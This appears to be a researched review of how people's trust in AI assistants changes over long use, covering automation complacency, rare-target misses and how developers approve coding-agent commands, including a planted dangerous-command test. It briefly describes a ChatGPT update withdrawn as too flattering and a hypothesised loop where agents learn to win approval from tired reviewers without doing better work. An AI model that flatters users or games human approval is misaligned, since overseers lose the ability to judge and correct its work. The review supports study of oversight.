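The task also gave people little reason to lose trust. Nobody marked the essays while participants were writing, so they had to check the model's answers themselves to find an invented fact or a weak argument. Participants chose when to stop prompting, after one to 25 turns, so the ratings from late turns come only from people who still wanted the model's help.

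### A ten-day programming project

Code gives users more feedback, because it often fails when they run it. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before and after an 80-minute lecture on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The lecture included a short exercise with the tool. The students then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines, and answered a third survey. Each time, they said whether their trust had changed since the start of that stage:

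| Stage | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture and first exercise | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Ten-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

The students' average trust did not fall. Their average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 on a five-point scale, but these changes were too small to be significant. The students' experiences diverged during the project. Of the 35 whose trust had risen after the lecture, about half reported a further rise and 40% reported a fall.

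Some students came to trust Copilot more during the project even though they noticed the same limit as students who came to trust it less. Among those whose trust fell, 54% said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do part of the work, as did 29% of those whose trust rose. One student wrote that Copilot could not find the right file even with the whole program as context, so the student had to find it.

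The largest change was in how well students felt they could predict the tool. They rated their agreement with a statement that they knew what Copilot would do next because they understood how it behaves. Agreement rose from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture and to 3.83 after the project. This could be a sign of better calibration, but Shah and colleagues did not test whether the students' predictions were correct. The first increase was also partly due to the teacher, who explained how language models work and pointed out some of Copilot's mistakes.

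The course had no comparison group, so its results cannot separate the effect of using Copilot from anything else that happened during those weeks. *Dear Diary* (2024) is stronger in this respect. This three-week randomised trial of Copilot, with over 200 engineers at a large software organisation, found that using such tools made engineers more likely to believe they are useful.

### Daily and weekly conversations

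In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the participant's answers to a long survey, and a third had no personal information. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them. The dropout rate was similar for each version.

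Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session, and willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08. The competence and usefulness ratings rose at about the same rate in all three versions, so the chatbot's growing knowledge of the user cannot be the main reason for the increase. Participants didn't find its replies any more appropriate as the days passed. They may have become better at asking for what they wanted, or more comfortable with the chatbot. They had little chance to discover bad advice, since it can take months to find out whether a suggestion about a strained friendship was wrong.

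Differences in willingness to take advice also narrowed. After the first session, people whose chatbot had their survey answers were 0.39 points less willing to take its advice than people whose chatbot had no information about them. The first group's willingness then rose by 0.05 points more per session, which would roughly halve the gap by the fifth day.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found less steady change over four weeks. They recruited users of Replika and Character.ai, two AI companion apps, and had them talk to a new, plain chatbot once a week. In the first week, participants rated the new chatbot about as intelligent as their own companion, but they rated it 0.81 points lower in the second week, 0.48 lower in the third and 0.24 lower in the fourth. Most of the 22 measures showed a similar dip and recovery, though none of them measured trust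 directly.

Hwang and colleagues interpret the recovery as people beginning to form the kind of relationship they have with their own companions. The dip may have occurred because participants first judged the new chatbot by the one they knew, then noticed how plain it was. But the chatbot also changed in the second week, when it became able to draw on earlier conversations.

The Eindhoven thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, examines how people respond to an AI whose performance changes, including in a two-week experiment with a delivery-planning task. Across its studies, the thesis concludes that some early experiences anchor people's behaviour, so they temporarily rely on the system too much or too little. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system. This tolerance helps trust recover, but the thesis notes that it may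 not always be appropriate.

### What could produce these paths

Several causes could produce similar averages, and different data would be needed to identify each:

| Possible cause | Expected path | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users become more skilled | A rise, then a plateau | The same users get better results from an unchanged model |
| Users discover the assistant's limits | A rise, then a fall | Trust falls after errors that users noticed, mainly on similar tasks |
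| Early expectations fade | People who start high and low converge | First ratings predict later ones less and less |
| Distrustful users leave | The average rises, but individuals do not change | People who leave had lower trust beforehand |
| The model improves | A rise after an update | New users also rate the new version higher |

Trust can level off without any of these causes. In the Beta model, each success adds less to trust than the one before, even if neither the user nor the assistant changes. Users' trust levels also converge in the model. Suppose one user starts at 0.90 (*a* = 9, *b* = 1) and another at 0.30 (*a* = 3, *b* = 7). After 40 successes that each add 1 to *a*, they are at 0.98 and 0.86. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* simulates a different mechanism, in which trust, positive feelings and use at first reinforce one another, and trust then levels off or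 declines as the emotional response weakens. A simulation can show that this mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it operates in real users.

The writing and programming results most plausibly differ because users could see errors more easily in some tasks than in others. Trust and perceived competence rose when people wrote essays or sought relationship advice, tasks where errors are hard to spot immediately. The programmers often had to repair Copilot's work, and their trust both rose and fell. Jones and colleagues found a similar contrast when they revealed the right answers to some chatbot users but not others. But the programmers also worked longer and on a harder task, so comparing them with the other users gives only suggestive evidence.

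### Who is still there to answer

Frequent users of an assistant tend to trust it more, but this does not show that use builds trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 among less frequent users. The researchers conclude that frequent use increased trust, but they surveyed the students only once, and those who distrusted ChatGPT may have used it less for that reason.

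The interviews show that an average can hide opposite changes in trust. One computer science student began to trust ChatGPT for finding information, then discovered that references it had given him did not exist. Another came to trust it more because he had checked its answers and found them "accurate or close enough".

If people like the first student stop using an assistant, average trust among its users rises even though nobody trusts it more. Suppose 50 users rate their trust at 5 and another 50 rate it at 3. If 30 of the second group leave, the average among the remaining users rises from 4.0 to 4.4. A company that surveys only its current users could mistake this for success.

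Dropout distorts the experiments less. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five sessions, so the rise in ratings cannot come from a change in who was answering. But people who left might not have shown the same rise. Shah and colleagues likewise included only students who completed all three surveys.

In the companion study, the number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 95 in the second and 84 in the fourth. Dropout cannot easily explain the recovery. The 11 people who left between the second and fourth weeks would have had to rate the chatbot more than four points below average for their departure to raise the average intelligence rating by 0.57 points. The researchers paid people to return, as in the house-search experiment, and the payments probably kept some disappointed users in the study.

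### When the model changes under the user

Experience with an assistant is useful only if the assistant stays similar enough for past results to predict future ones. Most companies replace or revise their models often, sometimes under the same product name. GPT-4o was unusually long-lived. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days and was available for 641 days in total, until February 2026.

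ChatGPT changed while people were using it, so someone with a year's experience of it had used several systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. By late September, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

Users may not notice when the model changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people use face-recognition software to look for other photographs of people in American Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches. For each search, the software used either an old or a new model, chosen at random, and participants judged whether it was the same model as in the previous search.

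Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not. Yet the old model returned 378 possible matches on average, while the new one returned 20 and was much more accurate. Participants rated the new model as more accurate, so they noticed better results without recognising that a different model had produced them.

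This is probably because the portrait usually changed from one search to the next, and its difficulty can make an old model look new or a new one look old. Language-model users have the same problem, because they rarely ask exactly the same question twice. A few bad answers could come from a worse model, harder questions or bad luck.

Users who can't tell that a model has changed carry their trust in the old one over to the new one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept their trust even after an update had made a system worse. Announcing updates does not necessarily solve this problem, since announcing a fictitious update raised trust in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues.

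### Better models that users rely on wrongly

An update can cause harm even if it makes the model more accurate overall. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps accepting those predictions, so misses the new errors.

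Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game in which players decided whether objects were defective, with suggestions from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct suggestion earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also have the right answer computed for them, for no gain or loss. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, so players could learn when to avoid its advice. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some groups received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

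Compared with players who had no update, players with the new version did better if it made no new kinds of error, for example by failing only on small blue squares, and worse if it failed on different objects, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The effect on earnings can be large. In 100 rounds, a player who has fully learned the old pattern accepts the 80 correct suggestions, avoids the 20 wrong ones and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version makes only 15 errors, but all on objects for which the player trusts Marvin. A player who carries on as before then accepts 65 correct suggestions and 15 wrong ones and earns $0.20. If the 15 errors had all been among the old 20, the player would still have earned $3.20, and could have earned $3.40 after learning which five objects Marvin now got right.

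Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The compatibility score is 65 ÷ 80 = 0.81 in the bad example and 1 in the good one. Real updates can score much lower. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its predictions improved overall, but the update scored only 0.40. They found that developers could often raise compatibility with little loss of accuracy by penalising new errors during training, although the last gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

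A single rating of trust in the whole system would not capture this kind of harm, because the user's mistake is about where the system fails. The Beta model would predict that trust rises after such an update, since successes become more frequent, and a higher overall rating would be correct.

### Reactions to real model releases

Public reactions to new models show that some users notice when the model changes, at least when a company announces it. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) compared about 668,000 posts from AI-focused Reddit communities before and after each release. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points. Users complained about losing GPT-4o, inconsistent behaviour and broken routines for writing and coding. The release of GPT-5.1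 partly reversed this increase. After the release of Claude 4, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points, but Anthropic had made its coding agent, Claude Code, widely available at the same time.

Some of the anger at GPT-5 fits the idea that an update can make what users have learned about a model useless. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks, refining their prompts and building workflows around its output, and felt that its removal had wasted that effort. OpenAI restored the model after the protests. Wu notes that the company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to a new model.

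These posts are weak evidence about trust. About 27% of the posts in the GPT-4o study expressed an emotional attachment to the model, but people can miss a model without ever having trusted what it said. The people who post after a release may also differ from those who posted before it. Neither set of posts includes users who accept the new model without comment and keep skipping the same checks, although they are most at risk from an incompatible update.

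A better study would follow the same users through a model update. It would collect trust ratings and plant errors before and after the update, on tasks where the model had improved and on tasks where it had become worse. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) lists the effect of software updates on trust as a question for such long-term research. Well-calibrated users would check more closely for a while after an update, even on tasks where they had good reason to trust the old version.

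## Why people check reliable systems less over time

People tend to check a system's work less the longer it has been reliable, which makes them less likely to notice if an update makes it worse. Some of this decline is sensible, because checks of a reliable system rarely find errors. The rest is complacency, which means checking too little given the error rate and the stakes. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish complacency from a sensible reduction in checking.

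### The flight simulation experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do a computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks and supervised an automatic system that watched four gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in detail for 24 people.

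In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved a pointer away from its normal position. The automation corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the pointer and press a key. For half the participants, the automation corrected the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9. Both halves therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block.

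The two groups caught similar shares of these malfunctions in the first ten minutes. The group with varying reliability then improved, catching more than 80% after the fourth block, while the detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The group that had experienced constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

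People whose automation missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions monitored it no more closely than people whose automation missed 2, so high reliability cannot fully explain why people stopped checking. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of an automated system and stop revising it unless its performance changes.

The task's design may also have helped maintain that opinion. If a participant didn't react to a malfunction, the simulation corrected it after ten seconds, so the participant never learned of the miss. The instructions also told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, which may have lowered detection in both groups but cannot explain the difference between them.

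### How attention links complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency together with automation bias, which means following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Automation bias leads to omission errors, such as a developer overlooking a problem because the agent did not report it, and commission errors, such as a developer running a harmful command because the agent recommended it.

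Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to the others, which will not get done otherwise. Usually nothing bad happens, or the person doesn't notice it, so they become more likely to do the same next time. If they notice a failure, they become less likely to do so.

This explanation fits the flight simulation, where people neglected the gauges only when they had other work. It also suggests that a developer who writes code while an agent runs will miss more errors than one who only reads the agent's commands.

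Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who looked at data that contradicted an automated aid and still followed its advice. These people may have looked without taking the data in, or explained the contradiction away. A record of which files a reviewer opened therefore does not prove that the reviewer checked them. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that both experts and beginners are vulnerable, and that practice alone does not remove the problem.

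### Long watches and rare targets

Two other effects can look like complacency even in a person who does not overtrust the system. One is the vigilance decrement, a decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted in *Attention-Boosting Protocols*, held that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is impossible in theory as well as in practice.

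People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that experiments on vigilance use fleeting signals, while a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An agent's log scrolling past a developer is like the fleeting signals, while a permission prompt that waits for an answer is more like the scan. The main danger with prompts is that the developer will miss a harmful one because nearly all the earlier ones were harmless.

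People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people searching simulated baggage had a miss rate four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most 10% of images contained a target, and of up to 30% among radiologists.

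*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from harmless items, did not change reliably. Their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target, became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations. That figure is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

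A stricter criterion can reduce the total number of mistakes while letting more targets through. For example, a reviewer catches 90% of an agent's bad commands and wrongly flags 10% of its good ones. With the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, the reviewer might catch 70% and wrongly flag 2%. If 20 commands in 1,000 are bad, the results are:

| Criterion | Bad commands missed | Good commands flagged | Total mistakes |
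|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Stricter | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The stricter criterion is better unless a missed bad command does about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. It often will, because a false alarm may take a minute to deal with and a deleted database may take days.

Feedback after every item made this shift larger. When a system rarely fails, accurate feedback mostly confirms that the last item was fine. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant was unreliable, and people needed feedback to learn that. So feedback can correct overtrust in an unreliable system and still make people less likely to catch the rare errors of a reliable one.

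Boredom may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens, and asked after a quarter of the screens whether their minds had been on the task. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some participants and 50% for others. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on accuracy. But it cannot explain why people who rarely saw targets were faster to answer that there was no target, because people whose minds wandered took longer to give that answer.

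Any of these causes could explain why people catch fewer problems in agent commands over time, or why code reviewers put in less effort. Warning a developer about overtrust would do little to help if the developer can no longer concentrate after an hour.

### When checking less is the right choice

Neville Moray, who had studied trust in the simulated milk plant, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that an operator is complacent. An operator with several instruments cannot look at them all at once, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. Researchers should call an operator complacent only if they can show that the operator checks less often than that schedule requires. Otherwise, as Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki, researchers are using the word "to blame the operator" for what may be a badly designed system.

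In the flight simulation, a malfunction that the automation missed was visible for only ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught about half, even if they recognised every malfunction they saw. But the group whose automation varied in reliability caught more malfunctions than the group whose automation had constant reliability, without doing measurably worse at steering or fuel management. The constant-reliability group could therefore probably have caught more without doing much worse at those tasks, so Moray and Inagaki's objection is less convincing for this experiment than for studies that measure only misses.

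*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a sampling model to earlier data to measure how efficiently people divided their attention. People using automation with constant, high reliability were less efficient than others, but they improved over time. If they had been growing complacent, their efficiency should have fallen.

The logic of optimal checking is easier to see with a single decision. A check is worth making if

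p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss that the check would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. A developer needs one minute to read a command properly, and has an 80% chance of spotting an error in it. An undetected error usually costs 300 minutes of repair work:

| Error rate | Loss from an error | Expected saving from a check | Worth one minute? |
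|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 minutes | 4.8 minutes | Yes |
| 0.2% | 300 minutes | 0.48 minutes | No |
| 0.2% | 10,000 minutes | 16 minutes | Yes |

If the agent improves from the first row to the second, the developer is right to stop reading every command. The break-even error rate, at which reading every command takes as much time as it saves, is about one error in 250 commands when an error loses 300 minutes and about one in 8,000 when it loses 10,000 minutes.

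The developer has to estimate *p* from the errors they notice. If the true error rate is 2% but they notice only one error in five, they will estimate it at 0.4%. The expected saving from a check then appears to be 0.96 minutes, just under the time a check takes, so a developer who applies the rule correctly stops checking, even though each check would save 4.8 minutes on average.

Tiredness and distraction also lower *d*. If the chance of spotting an error falls to 10%, a one-minute check saves only 0.6 minutes on average, less time than it takes, even at the 2% error rate. The developer would then do better to take a break or to check fewer commands more carefully.

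The rule counts only the errors that a check prevents directly, but checks also show whether the error rate has changed. Checking a few commands at random can therefore be worthwhile even when the errors prevented would not justify the effort. However, random checks can be slow to reveal a change. If an update raises the error rate from 0.2% to 2%, a developer who reads one command in 20 will find, on average, only about one error in the next 1,000 commands.

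### Habits that persist when the stakes rise

The rule is most likely to fail when the stakes change but the user keeps the same habit. An agent may spend weeks editing test files and then ask permission to change a live customer database. The prompt looks the same, and the developer may approve it as usual, even though the loss from an error has risen from 300 minutes to 10,000 minutes.

Search experiments suggest that high stakes only partly offset the effect of experience. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. But when reward and frequency conflicted, how often a target appeared affected their search more than its reward did. Small laboratory rewards matter much less to people than the risk of losing a database, so the experiment may understate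 how much people adjust to serious danger.

Drivers can become more disengaged over weeks of using automation, even when the stakes are high. In a 2021 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ian Reagan and colleagues followed 20 drivers for four weeks. Some of the cars could keep themselves centered in the lane as well as control their speed. At the end of the month, drivers using this feature were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or looking at a phone.

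The number of drivers was small, and drivers who show signs of disengagement may still notice hazards. But the trend toward disengagement is unlikely to be an efficient response to a reliable system. Crashes can be fatal, so even a very low failure rate would justify watching the road.

People may repeat a risk after taking it safely just once. Aerossurance describes a British track team that walked back from its work site near Doncaster in 2015 without having trains stopped on the line. Nothing happened, so the team assumed it could do the same after lunch, which led to a near miss. Everyone in the team agreed that complacency had played a part. However, investigators examine only the cases that go wrong, so they cannot tell how often other teams took the same risk safely.

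### The irony of automation

Even a person who notices a failure may no longer know how to deal with it, a problem Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice but has to handle the hardest cases. Operators are also supposed to judge whether the system is working correctly, although it is often installed because it does the job better than the operators can.

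Evidence on skill loss gives this argument some support. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. These mental skills seemed to last better in pilots who kept actively supervising the automation.

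A more recent study found a possible loss of skill within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The two periods involved different patients, whom the researchers did not assign at random, so something other than skill loss may explain part of the drop.

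If a developer's skills decline in the same way, the chance *d* of finding an error falls even when they read every command. Each check is then less useful, so the developer has a reason to check less often, which gives them even less practice.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must pursue their own goals while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and outputs. They tire of approving requests, take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, and gradually lose the skills they need to judge its work.

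Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train on it. But tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so this training could lead the agent to produce more of them. Users would then have even less reason to look closely, and the agent would learn to win approval without necessarily doing better work.

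The paper presents no new data, and the evidence for its steps is uneven:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People supervising automation miss more of its failures | Measured in laboratory tasks with competing work |
| Using automation weakens the skills needed to judge it | Measured in a few occupations, with mixed results |
| Supervising an agent weakens those skills | Inferred mainly from studies of people using automation |
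| Careless approvals train agents to produce work that is easier to approve | Inferred; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" |

The third step matters most for the paper's slogan. Using a system is different from supervising it, so studies of use cannot show that supervision is harmful. The pilots who actively supervised their automation seemed to keep more of their mental skills, which suggests that passive supervision does more damage than careful checking. To test the slogan directly, researchers would have to give people the same agent, have some check its work closely and others only use it, and later compare how well the two groups find errors.

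Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. That evidence comes from measurements during a writing task, so it does not show that those people would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The first argument is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder. But part of their evidence that adaptation is failing comes from users who report difficulty paying attention, and some of those users may be right to pay less attention to low-risk actions.

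### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

The flight simulation suggests that varying the automation's reliability could keep people checking it. A company would be unlikely to make a good agent worse for this purpose, but it could plant errors and remove them before they do harm. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T was present on 10% of 250 ordinary screens. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. This raised the share of all screens with a T to 25%. Students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens than they did without the extra screens, and they rarely reported a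 T that wasn't there.

Another experiment used two kinds of target, and people improved most at finding the kind that was planted more often. Planted targets seem to work by making people expect targets more often and look toward similar shapes. So a developer who sees many planted file deletions may get better at noticing deletions but not at noticing a command that leaks a password.

Planted targets also have drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version, which used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Several simpler remedies have done worse, and Becker and colleagues list studies in which showing people which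 areas they had not looked at, or making them wait before answering, did not remove the effect of rarity.

Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants manual control of the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and those participants caught more failures after the automation took over again. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting harm to performance when people resumed manual control. This is weak evidence that short switches are harmless, because each group had only six people.

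A developer could return to manual work by writing some commands without the agent each week. This would take time but give practice in the skill needed to judge the agent's commands. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises, along with breaks, rotating tasks between people and rewarding careful reviews, but they do not test these measures on people supervising agents.

Training can also expose people to failures before they form a habit. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that this could happen. Those who saw the failures later checked more of the information they needed to verify the aid's advice. They still did not check everything, and the training did not reliably prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

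## How users approve an AI agent's actions over long use

Users of coding agents often check the agent's actions by answering permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. A developer who uses the agent all day may answer hundreds of prompts, nearly all about harmless commands. People in search experiments missed the most targets under similar conditions.

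### What a prompt asks

A prompt shows the agent's proposed command, and the user can refuse it, approve it once or approve similar commands in advance. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, advance approval lasts for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Claude Code users can also add "allow-rules" to a settings file, each of which approves a class of commands until someone deletes the rule. Or they can switch to a mode that runs almost everything without a prompt, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends only for isolated environments such as virtual machines.

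How often an AI agent asks for permission depends on the agent and its settings. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls in one week. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. At that rate, a task with 200 tool calls would produce about 32 permission requests.

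Even a user who reads an approval prompt may not learn what the command will do, in which case careful reading is hardly worth the effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains. We can't tell from public reports how common either problem is, because few people post about a prompt that worked.

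### Approval rates and standing permissions

Users approve almost every action an agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, and Giri and Raina give 97.1% for Kiro. Anthropic takes its figure as a sign that many users approve reflexively, but the rate alone is not enough evidence for that. If one command in 100 is bad, a developer who reads every command and refuses only the bad ones will approve 99%.

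Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Even developers who read everything closely would probably reject more plans than commands, because a plan contains more to disagree with. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

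Settings files are better evidence that users have stopped checking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% with rules such as allowing every Python program, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. Rules this broad were written by almost everyone who wrote a rule if these are percentages of all active users, or by about a quarter of active users if they are percentages of the rule-writers. Anthropic says the share is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

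Other users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, as do 13.4% of Kiro sessions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that even inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

A standing permission can do more damage than a single careless approval because it still applies after the agent moves from test files to a customer database. Standing permissions also make the approval rate harder to interpret. They mostly remove routine prompts, so the refusal rate for the remaining prompts should rise. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and it was higher in August. Better agents, less careful users or a different way of counting could each explain the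 increase.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether users are paying attention, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic ran a test with planted ones. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same dangerous commands to its classifier, a language model used to assess whether an action is safe enough to run.

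The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

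Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated prompt, would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Only testers whose sessions produced at least 50 prompts could see the command that late, and they may have approved prompts faster from the start or worked on different tasks. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same number of prompts and place the dangerous one at random.

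The 13.6% figure is also a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects. The testers were reviewing code that wasn't theirs, and a bad command could not harm them. Developers whose own database was at risk would probably read more closely. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and real mistakes are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

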